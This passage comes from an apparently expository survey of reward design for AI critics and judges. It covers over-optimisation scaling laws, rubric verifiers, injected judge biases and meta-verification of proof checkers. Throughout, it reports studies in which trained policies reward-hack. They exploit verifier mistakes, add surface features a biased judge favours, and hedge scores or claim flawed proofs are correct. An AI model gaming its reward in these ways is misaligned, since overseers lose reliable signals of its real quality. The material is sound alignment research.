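The combined version, however, had higher overlap than the word-prediction model and the best human ratings of all three. Optimising overlap alone made the text worse, but optimising it alongside word prediction may have helped slightly. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) also kept ordinary training to constrain the text. Current methods such as GRPO do something similar by penalising the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself.

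A modern critic trained on overlap would therefore probably not end its comments in fragments. The fall in relevance matters more for critics, though it was smaller (0.8 points, compared with 2.6 for readability). With a fluent model and a drift penalty, the more likely failure is a well-written comment that repeats reviewers' most common phrases and complaints.

### Rewards for code review comments

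Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, tried two other kinds of reward in a system called CoRAL. They fine-tuned CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter code model, on human review comments from GitHub, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They added a drift penalty because the model might otherwise produce meaningless text that earned a high reward.

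One reward was the embedding similarity between the model's comment and the human one. The other was based on how a second model revised the code in response to the comment. The more successful version of this second reward used CrystalBLEU, a variant of BLEU for code, to compare that revision with the programmer's.

During training, the average embedding similarity reward rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and the CrystalBLEU reward from 0.77 to 0.84. The comments' median BLEU score against the human comments was 7.05 before reinforcement learning, 7.68 with the similarity reward and 8.67 with the CrystalBLEU reward. Surprisingly, the reward for revised code increased word overlap more than the reward for similar meaning. Perhaps comments that specify an edit tend to name the same variables and functions as the human reviewer. A gain of 1.6 points on a measure that doesn't correlate with relevance is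 poor evidence of better diagnosis.

The better evidence comes from a comparison in which OpenAI's o3-mini was asked to choose the more useful of two comments. Across 1,000 pairs, it chose the CrystalBLEU-trained critic's comment 70% of the time and the comment from the critic that was only fine-tuned 25% of the time. People who judged 100 pairs agreed with o3-mini on 76. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran this comparison only for the CrystalBLEU reward, so we don't know whether the critic trained on semantic similarity also wrote more useful comments.

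The CrystalBLEU reward still depends on a single reference, although that reference is now code. If a comment points out a real fault other than the one the programmer fixed, the second model will fix that fault, and its revision will differ from the programmer's. A comment that dictates the expected edit may also score higher than one that explains the problem. The score was already 0.77 before reinforcement learning, probably because most revisions change only a few lines, so a useless comment would lower it only slightly.

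None of the critics discussed here was rewarded for its BLEU or ROUGE score against a reference critique. Ben Sghaier and colleagues believe they were the first to use reinforcement learning to write review comments, although Jiang and colleagues describe a 2024 system, CodeMentor, that learned from experts' feedback. The case against rewarding critics for lexical overlap therefore rests on studies of how well it measures quality and on the analogy with summarisation. That is enough reason to avoid such a reward, but it doesn't establish how much the reward would harm a current model.

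### Matching a human peer review

A scientific peer review leaves more room for legitimate disagreement than a comment on code, since it covers a whole paper. It also usually comes with a numerical score, so developers can reward agreement with the text, the score or both. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI reviewers and describes several that use reinforcement learning, mostly with a mixture of rewards. Some newer systems learn from authors' responses to reviewers.

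In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) reward similarity to a human-written review. They reject BLEU because a review that used similar words to argue the opposite of the reference would score well. Instead they use POLAR, a 7-billion-parameter model that estimates how closely one text matches another in substance. They also reward the review's format, its use of a literature search and the accuracy of its citations.

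People compared each system's reviews with human-written ones and chose the better of each pair. The table shows these results alongside four automatic measures of similarity to the human review. The reranker, which was not part of the reward, is a separate model that reads two reviews together and estimates how well they match.

| System | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-1 | POLAR | Reranker | Preferred to the human review |
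|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.008 | 0.329 | −2.05 | 0.95 | 90% |
| InternReviewer | 0.012 | 0.354 | −0.91 | 0.90 | 85% |
| Qwen3-30B, its starting model | 0.018 | 0.341 | −2.36 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.010 | 0.234 | −3.67 | 0.77 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.011 | 0.228 | −4.26 | 0.59 | 25% |

The system that the human judges liked best has the lowest BLEU-4 score. ROUGE-1 does better, as it separates the three popular systems from the other two. The reranker puts all five in the same order as the judges. POLAR's order differs only in putting InternReviewer, which was trained with POLAR as its reward, far ahead of GPT-5.2. A model that had begun to exploit its reward would produce this pattern, but with five systems it could also be chance.

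The improvement over the starting model is small and uncertain. All the published preference rates are multiples of five points, as they would be with 20 comparisons per system. If there were 20, InternReviewer won only one more than its starting model. Su and colleagues also had a language model compare the two directly in three separate runs. InternReviewer won 60%, 50% and 35% of the comparisons, and Su and colleagues concluded that such judges are too unstable to use.

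Any improvement also can't confidently be credited to the similarity reward. The POLAR term is 2 tanh(s/10), where s is the POLAR score, so it rose by only about 0.28 during training. The total reward rose by about 3.9, mostly because of the citation rules.

People preferred even the untrained starting model's reviews to the human ones 80% of the time. The human reviews may be a poor standard to imitate, or people comparing two reviews may be swayed by thoroughness and polish. Neither explanation supports using similarity to a human review to measure how well a critic diagnoses problems.

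### Agreeing on the score and missing the error

Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, reward agreement with the average score s̄ that human reviewers gave a paper. If the critic's score is ŝ, on a scale from 1 to 10, this part of the reward is

$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{|\hat{s}-\bar{s}|}{9}\right)$$

A critic that is off by one point still gets 0.89. If papers' scores typically lie about 1.2 points from the overall average, a critic that gave every paper the average score would get 0.87. Besides this term, Fang and colleagues reward complete reviews and valid actions, and later in training they add a language model's ratings of technical depth and of how well the criticisms are tied to the paper.

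They tested ProReviewer and six other systems on 115 papers, each with one planted logical error, from a dataset that Gurevych had built with Nils Dycke. A system got credit if it mentioned the error among the paper's weaknesses. The table compares these results with the systems' score agreement, calculated with the formula above on a separate set of 1,000 papers.

| System | Underlying model | Score agreement | Planted errors found |
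|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 2% |
| DeepReview | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.85 | 5% |
| ReviewRL | Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 17% |
| ProReviewer | Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 0.88 | 27% |
| AgentReview | Qwen3.5-397B, prompted | 0.78 | 15% |
| TreeReview | Qwen3.5-397B, prompted | 0.80 | 19% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | Qwen3.5-397B, prompted | 0.83 | 21% |

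CycleReviewer and DeepReview agreed with human scores more closely than any of the prompted systems, but the prompted systems found at least three times as many errors. Part of the reason must be size, since the prompted systems' underlying model has about fifty times as many parameters. The comparison also doesn't show that a reward for agreement caused CycleReviewer and DeepReview to miss errors, because they learned by imitating example reviews. The two systems that did receive such a reward found many more errors, perhaps because of their other rewards. But a developer who chose a critic by its score agreement could easily end up with one that misses 95% of planted errors.

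ReviewRL and ProReviewer had the same underlying model and the same rewards, and their score agreement was almost identical. Fang and colleagues attribute ProReviewer's advantage to its review log, in which it records claims to check, open questions and evidence as it reads. The difference is about 11 errors on 115 papers, so some of it could be chance. Fang and colleagues also gave the same procedure to the untrained 397-billion-parameter model. Of all the systems built on that model, this one had the highest ratings for review quality and the lowest score agreement, at 0.72.

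Five experienced reviewers also compared ProReviewer's reviews with those of the other systems on 50 papers, without knowing which system wrote each review. They preferred ProReviewer to every other system on actionability, grounding in the paper and technical depth. But a reader comparing two reviews may not notice an error that both missed, and ProReviewer missed 73% of the planted errors. In some of those cases, it had recorded the error in its log but left it out of the review.

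## What happens to models trained against a flawed judge

When a critic supplies the reward for another model, that model receives only a number based on the verdict, not the critique. If the critic's reasons are poor, its verdicts may stop being right once the model trains against it. For example, a critic that relies on surface cues, such as a program's length and comments, may do well on a test set. But the model can earn a high reward by writing longer programs with more comments and the same faults, and the critic then becomes less accurate on the programs it has to judge.

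### A large reward model in place of people

To measure this damage, researchers have to know how good the policy's answers really are throughout training, and asking people every time is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, instead treats the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality of the answers. The team used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and then optimised policies against the proxies. They scored the policies' answers with the gold model but did not use those scores in training. All of these reward models output a number without giving reasons.

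The team optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, while the policy stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. Either way, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the optimised policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

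$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficient a sets how steeply the gold score climbs at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence can be calculated from n as log n − (n − 1)/n. The curve peaks at d = a/2b, where the gain is a²/4b. With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers, and the gain there is 1 standard deviation of the gold score.

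| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, picking from 60,000 answers is hardly better than picking from four. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

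The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, or a KL divergence of 7.4. The formula can't be right close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward, so the team warned against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked higher and at a greater divergence. Policy size made little difference across the two sizes the team tried. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. A penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, but the team suspected that this result depends heavily on the training settings.

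### What later work has confirmed and revised

Several later studies found the same rise and fall in other settings. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Rafailov and colleagues saw similar declines in direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the pattern for checklist-based rewards. On a set of hard medical questions, the policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

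Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh labels as the policy changes. With k rounds over the same total distance d, the gold score should rise by an extra b·d·log k, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The survey describes later experiments by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining slowed over-optimisation but each round added less than the one before, as the formula predicts.

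The shape of the curve is less general than the original experiment suggested. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points to an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. For example, a proxy that gives every answer one point too many is inaccurate but harmless, because it still ranks the answers correctly. At the other extreme, in *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a legal model for citations, legal jargon and length. The true reward never rose, and the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the model ran out of space before stating its answer.

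The original paper found that more preference data helped but could not fit a clean formula to the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They assume that the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons in the data, K the KL divergence, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. No policy can then gain more than

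$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The K in this formula explains why the gold score initially rises with the square root of the divergence. When n is large, the best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and selecting it produces a divergence of roughly log n. The data term arises because M comparisons contain at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the limit stops rising at a divergence of 7.6, which corresponds to choosing from about 5,400 answers. Ten times as much data would raise the limit by only 14%.

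Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and it accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the gain. The formula describes how much a policy can gain from a given amount of data, but it doesn't predict how far the gold score falls if training continues past that point.

### Checklists and the models that apply them

The proxies in these experiments were smaller copies of the judge that defined the truth. For open-ended questions, developers now often use a rubric instead, which is a list of weighted criteria such as "mentions that the drug can cause drowsiness". A language model called a verifier marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. The policy can exploit mistakes by the verifier or gaps in the rubric.

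Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed a reference panel. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed on 92.1% in each domain.

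Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test questions in each field. The team looked at new credits, which are criteria that the verifier marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak verifier, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

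A verifier with 92% agreement can still get up to a fifth or a quarter of its new credits wrong, as happened here, because new credits are a small share of its decisions. Suppose an answer is judged on 100 criteria. Between two checks, the policy learns to meet ten more, and the verifier wrongly credits another two. Those are only two new errors in 100 decisions, but they make up 17% of the twelve new credits. Some wrong credits would appear even if the policy had learned nothing, because its answers vary from one check to the next. The strong verifier's steady rate of wrong new credits is therefore only weak evidence of exploitation. The weak verifier's rising rate is much better evidence, especially as its reward kept climbing while the panel's levelled off.

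Mahmoud and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of the 53,447 wrong credits, and grouped the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the verifier had accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion. In 35%, it had credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it had accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A policy trained on the strong verifier therefore had the same kinds of loophole available, though fewer of them.

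Results were similar on HealthBench, an outside set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained on the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained on the strong verifier improved until the end. The team repeated the weak-verifier medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The wrong share again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, in line with the earlier finding that over-optimisation depends little on the policy's size.

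A more accurate verifier can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. The panel compared answers from the medical policy trained on the strong verifier with answers from the same model before training. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

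The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, while less than 9% rewarded accuracy or leaving something out. A long answer that covers every listed topic can score well even if several of its claims are false. About three quarters of the weight in HealthBench also rewards content for being present, so the strong-verifier policy's steady improvement there doesn't show whether its answers got better overall. Still, the stronger verifier reduced the damage. When answers were judged without rubrics, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31.

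AI models made all of these comparisons, and the team trained only one policy per setting. The panel members agreed with medical and science experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agreed with one another in earlier studies. But the case against the rubrics depends on the panel's preferences between whole answers, which weren't checked by that comparison with experts.

The training reward did not reveal the decline under the weak verifier, since it was still rising at the end. A better signal came from the policy's own probabilities. The team had the policy write answers with the rubric provided, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy when the rubric was removed. This gap shrank as the policy learned the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it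 to decide when to stop training.

### Two judges with nearly the same accuracy

Lai and colleagues compared the effects of two judges with almost the same accuracy, whereas the verifiers in the rubric experiment differed in accuracy. In the earlier audit, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B was within 0.6 points on all three datasets, but RRM-32B's rate of spurious correctness was 17 to 26 points higher.

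The team used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B (the policy). The judge compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model, and the reward was +1 if it preferred the policy's answer and −1 otherwise. To keep the policy from winning by writing longer answers, the team gave −1 to any answer much longer than the fixed one. The reward rose steadily with both judges. The average score across eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1 for the policy trained with the Qwen3-14B judge, but the performance of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed during training.

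Lai and colleagues state that high spurious correctness directly drives this kind of decline. Comparing two judges can't establish that, because they differ in much more than their critiques. RRM-32B is more than twice as large and was trained differently. It may have rewarded some layout or phrasing that the policy discovered, which may or may not be connected to its poor critiques. Benchmark accuracy is also measured on other models' answers, and either judge could be much better or worse on the policy's answers. The paper describes one training run per judge, and a second run might have gone differently.

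The paper's wider comparison adds judges that the team had trained itself. It correlates the average score of each policy with two properties of its judge:

| Property of the judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of right verdicts | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Share of right verdicts with sound critiques | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Accuracy may matter more than these correlations suggest, because they seem to cover just seven judges and the one policy that collapsed has a large influence on them. The paper lists policy scores for six judges, excluding RRM-32B. Among those six, accuracy correlates with the policy's score at 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 on the three benchmarks, while the share of right verdicts with sound critiques correlates at 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92. That share is still the better predictor on every benchmark, but accuracy is also a fairly good one.

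The six judges are also closely related. They are two Qwen3 models, the same two after verdict-only training, and the same two after training that also rewarded their reasons. The last pair gave the soundest critiques and produced the best policies, so most of the correlation reflects the success of one training method. The correlation makes it more plausible that sound critiques are a sign of a safer judge, but it doesn't show that a developer could use them to pick the best judge from a set of unrelated models.

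### Adding one bias to a judge

Changing one thing about a judge and keeping the rest fixed would be a clearer test of cause. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this with rubric rewards in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer normally. A second copy checked for a chosen surface feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. The features were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and explicit self-praise. The bonus was large, since a normal score above 0.5 counted as success at the task.

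The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each bias on two datasets, for eight runs in total. In six runs, the policy learned to produce the feature the bias rewarded, and the total reward kept rising while the normal score stalled or fell. In the other two, the policy never found the bias. The researchers think this was because the feature was rare in answers to those questions.

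All six exploited biases reduced what the policies learned. On a test of following instructions, training without a bias raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with one lowered it to between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, training without a bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The three policies trained with a bias scored between 36.1 and 44.4, and two of them finished slightly above the starting score.

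Policies began exploiting some biases much sooner than others. On the instruction-following data, exploitation of the word bias began around step 116 and of the self-praise bias around step 478. Wang, Hao and colleagues traced this to how often the feature appeared in good answers early in training. If good answers tended to have the feature, normal training made it more common, and the policy soon began to exploit the judge's bonus for it. A surface cue helps a critic score well on a benchmark only if it goes along with quality, so the cues that help a critic are also the ones a policy is likely to exploit first.

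The experiment shows that a judge's bias toward a surface feature can be enough to spoil training. Because the team built that bias into the score and didn't examine critiques, we can't conclude that a judge that writes poor critiques has such a bias.

### Policies trained on judges with better reasons

If poor critiques are a symptom of unreliable verdicts, policies should turn out better when trained with judges rewarded for their reasons as well as their verdicts. Four teams have tested this by training one policy with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts and another with a judge also rewarded for its reasons. The table shows results from three of the teams.

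| Source and test | Before training | Verdict-only judge | Judge also rewarded for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, hard prompts | 12.6 | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, creative writing | 41.1 | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| Lai and colleagues, 8B judge, eight benchmarks | 53.9 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B judge, eight benchmarks | 53.9 | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| Li and colleagues, IFEval | 84.8 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
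| Li and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | 39.6 | 40.5 | 42.8 |
| Li and colleagues, creative writing | 15.2 | 19.2 | 21.4 |

The judges rewarded for reasons produced the better policy in every row. The verdict-only judges also improved their policies in every row except IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, so a judge with serious flaws can still be useful for a while. Li and colleagues trained their policies for only 100 steps, which may have been too few to reach a peak like those at 200 and 240 steps in the rubric experiments, although steps in different set-ups aren't directly comparable.

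Wang, Liu and colleagues report an advantage of 7.1 points on creative writing, well outside their range of uncertainty, and 2.1 points on hard prompts, which is within it. They suggest that creative prompts often contain requirements, such as a strict word limit, that a judge can miss and still earn a verdict-only reward.

Wang, Wang and colleagues had four AI models choose the better answer from their two policies. The policy trained on the judge whose reasons had been rewarded won 52.3% of the comparisons, lost 39.4% and tied the rest. It also wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result. All four models favored it, but its lead was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and less than 6 with Kimi K2.5.

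The same team also used each judge to pick the best of n answers. On the HumanEval+ programming problems, the policy solved 77.1% without selection. With n at 2, 4 and 8, the verdict-only judge's picks solved 76.3%, 75.8% and 75.0%, while the other judge's picks solved 77.0%, 81.0% and 86.0%. The verdict-only judge's decline is three or four problems and could be chance, but it clearly failed to find the better programs. It did better on mathematics, where picking from eight answers raised the score from 62.9% to 66.0%, compared with 67.6% for the other judge.

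As a baseline, Lai and colleagues also trained policies with the original Qwen3 models as judges. These policies averaged 58.1 with the 8B judge and 59.1 with the 14B judge, nearly the same as with the verdict-only versions (57.6 and 59.4). Verdict-only training therefore made little difference to the policies, even where it made the judge more accurate. The 14B judge's critiques became clearly worse during that training, but the policy trained with it scored no lower. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the soundness of a judge's critiques largely determines how well its policies turn out.

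In that paper, the gains from rewarding reasons came mostly from two chat benchmarks. With the 8B judge, the gains were 4.9 points on WildBench and 6.4 on Arena-Hard, but scores on the two tests of single- and multi-turn instruction following fell by more than 3 points each. On the 2025 AIME mathematics problems, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge fell from 67.6 to 58.3, and the policy trained with the judge rewarded for its reasons fell to 64.2.

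Li and colleagues reran two of the earlier methods alongside their new one, EnGRICH, and only EnGRICH gave clear gains over the verdict-only policy. A judge trained with the method of Wang, Wang and colleagues produced a policy that scored within 0.6 points of the verdict-only policy on all three tests. The method of Wang, Liu and colleagues led to slightly worse scores than the verdict-only policy on all three.

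These reruns were not entirely fair to the earlier work. The method of Wang, Liu and colleagues needs human critiques, so its judge trained on only 12,000 comparisons, while the verdict-only judge trained on 60,000. Li and colleagues also used different models from the original papers and were promoting their own method. Still, the earlier advantages did not carry over to a new set-up, which suggests they depend on the models, the data or the details of how the reward scores a judge's reasons.

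## Rewarding the stated reasons as well as the verdict

The obvious fix for a verdict-only reward is to base part of the reward on the critique. Someone or something then has to judge the critique, and the critic can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes, much as it can learn to guess labels.

### Invented errors in mathematical proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into the problem when they trained a model to check proofs. Their critic, which they call a verifier, reads a problem and a proof and describes any errors it finds. It then gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or gaps, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs on the same scale. If they gave a proof the score s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier's reward was

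$$R_{\text{score}} = 1-|s'-s|$$

A verifier can earn much of this reward without reading the proof. If it always answers 0.5, it is never off by more than 0.5, so it earns at least half marks on every proof, and 0.75 on average if half of the proofs deserve 0.5. Hedging can also raise the expected reward of a verifier that does read the proof. If it assigns a 40% probability to 0, 40% to 1 and 20% to 0.5, its expected reward is 0.6 for answering 0.5 and 0.5 for answering 0 or 1.

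Shao and colleagues worried more about the errors that the verifier described. If it gives a flawed proof the right score, it gets full marks even if every error on its list is imaginary. They therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. The meta-verifier gives 0 if all of the reported errors are imaginary and 0.5 if only some are. If they are all real, it gives 1, or 0.5 if the analysis is inaccurately worded or its score doesn't fit the errors it reports. The verifier's new reward is the product of the two marks, as long as its output has the required format:

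$$R = R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The table applies these rules to a proof that deserves 0.5 because it skips one small step.

| Verifier's analysis | Score reward | Meta-verifier's mark | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the skipped step, scores 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports only an imaginary error, scores 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports the skipped step and an imaginary error, scores 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
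| Reports no errors, scores 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports no errors, scores 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row shows a gap in the remedy. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones. It checks for invented faults, and only the score reward can penalize missed ones. If a proof has three fatal flaws, a verifier that names one of them and scores the proof 0 receives the full reward. That is enough if only the score matters, but the proof's author would want to know about all three flaws.

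On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores it gave the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier marked the analyses, and the verifier had just been trained to get high marks from it, so some of the gain may come from learning the meta-verifier's quirks. The average also includes analyses that report no errors, which easily get full marks. If these were half of the total and all scored 1, the average quality of the others would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92.

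Shao and colleagues run the verifier many times to catch errors that a single analysis would miss. If one analysis has a 10% chance of spotting a subtle gap, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 will spot it. The meta-verifier then filters out the false alarms, since checking a reported error is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling of new proofs. A proof received the lowest score that any analysis gave it if enough analyses giving that score passed the meta-verifier's checks.

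The team used the same idea to train a proof-writing model to assess its own work honestly. Without this training, the model tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the quality of the proof and 0.24 to the model's critique of it. The critique scored the proof and listed its errors, and the verifier checked both. A model with a worthless proof could thus get 0.24 for describing its flaws accurately but nothing for claiming it was correct. Mathematicians gave the finished system 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparable system without the meta-verifier, so this score doesn't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

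### Comparing reasons with a person's

Other teams have tried to reward good reasons for preferring one answer to another. Models have more trouble checking critiques of this kind without help. In the test described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged more of the 49 hand-labelled critiques correctly with the human critique than without it. The improvement was larger for GPT-5-mini, the cheaper model that Wang, Wang and colleagues used to compute rewards. It agreed with 24 of the 49 labels on its own and with 42 when it compared the critiques' main arguments with those in the human critique.

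Wang, Liu and colleagues reward a critic for listing the reasons that human annotators gave, preferably near the top of its list. A model first matches the critic's reasons with the annotators' points, one to one. The score is then the average precision, a measure from research on search engines:

$$AP = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k\, I_k$$

Here |H| is the number of human points, I_k is 1 if the critic's kth reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and P_k is the share of its first k reasons that match. Suppose the annotators noted that a program's loop leaves out n and that the program mishandles negative inputs. A critic that gives these as its first and third reasons scores (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. If they are its second and third reasons, the score is (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or 0.58. The reward is this score if the verdict is right and zero otherwise.

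In RM-NLHF, the method of Wang, Wang and colleagues, a good critique earns a bonus. GPT-5-mini calculates an F1 score for how well the critique's key arguments match the human ones. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong}\\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 \le 0.5\\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 > 0.5\end{cases}$$

with a penalty of −1 for output in the wrong format. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. A critique earns no bonus when its verdict is wrong, because such critiques are almost always flawed.

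R-Align, from Lai and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and the critique identifies the decisive reasons in a reference critique, and 0 otherwise. GPT-OSS-120B runs this check during training because Gemini 3 Pro, which ran it in the audit, would have cost too much.

### The group of eight with better rewards

These designs differ in how they treat a right verdict with an unsound argument. In the group of eight critiques from earlier sections, two had right verdicts and sound arguments, four had right verdicts and unsound arguments, and two had wrong verdicts. The table shows the advantage GRPO would give each kind of critique if the check on the reasons made no mistakes.

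| Reward | Right verdict, sound reasons | Right verdict, unsound reasons | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| All or nothing | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Bonus with λ = 1 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Bonus with λ = 0.5 | +1.15 | +0.23 | −1.61 |

With all-or-nothing credit, training discourages lucky verdicts as strongly as wrong ones. The bonus gives different rewards to wrong verdicts, lucky verdicts, and correct verdicts with correct reasons, but at λ = 0.5 training still encourages lucky verdicts to some extent.

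All of the designs also help when a program is easy to judge. If all eight verdicts are right, the critic learns nothing from a verdict-only reward, but a reward for reasons still separates the sound critiques from the rest. With all-or-nothing credit, the critic can also learn nothing from a hard program, because every reward is zero if none of the eight critiques is sound, even if some verdicts are right. In that case, the bonus design still rewards the correct verdicts, just as a verdict-only reward would.

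The size of the bonus, λ, can determine whether a critic learns to diagnose. The critic that switched between tracing the code and using a shortcut gave the right verdict 72.5% of the time when it traced and 85% when it used the shortcut, so a verdict-only reward favoured the shortcut. In 47.5% of its traces, it both found the fault and gave the right verdict. With the bonus, the average reward is 0.725 + 0.475λ for tracing and still 0.85 for the shortcut, so tracing is rewarded more if λ is above 0.26. If the check wrongly passed 30% of the unsound critiques with right verdicts, some shortcut critiques would also get the bonus, and λ would have to be above 0.42.

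### Gains in verdicts and in critiques

Three of the teams compared critics trained with their reward against critics trained on verdicts alone. The table gives the percentage of right verdicts.

| Source and critic | Test | Verdict-only reward | Reward for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, 14B | RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, 14B | JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
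| Wang, Liu and colleagues, 30B | RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, 30B | JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues, 7B | Average of seven tests | 61.6 | 63.4 |
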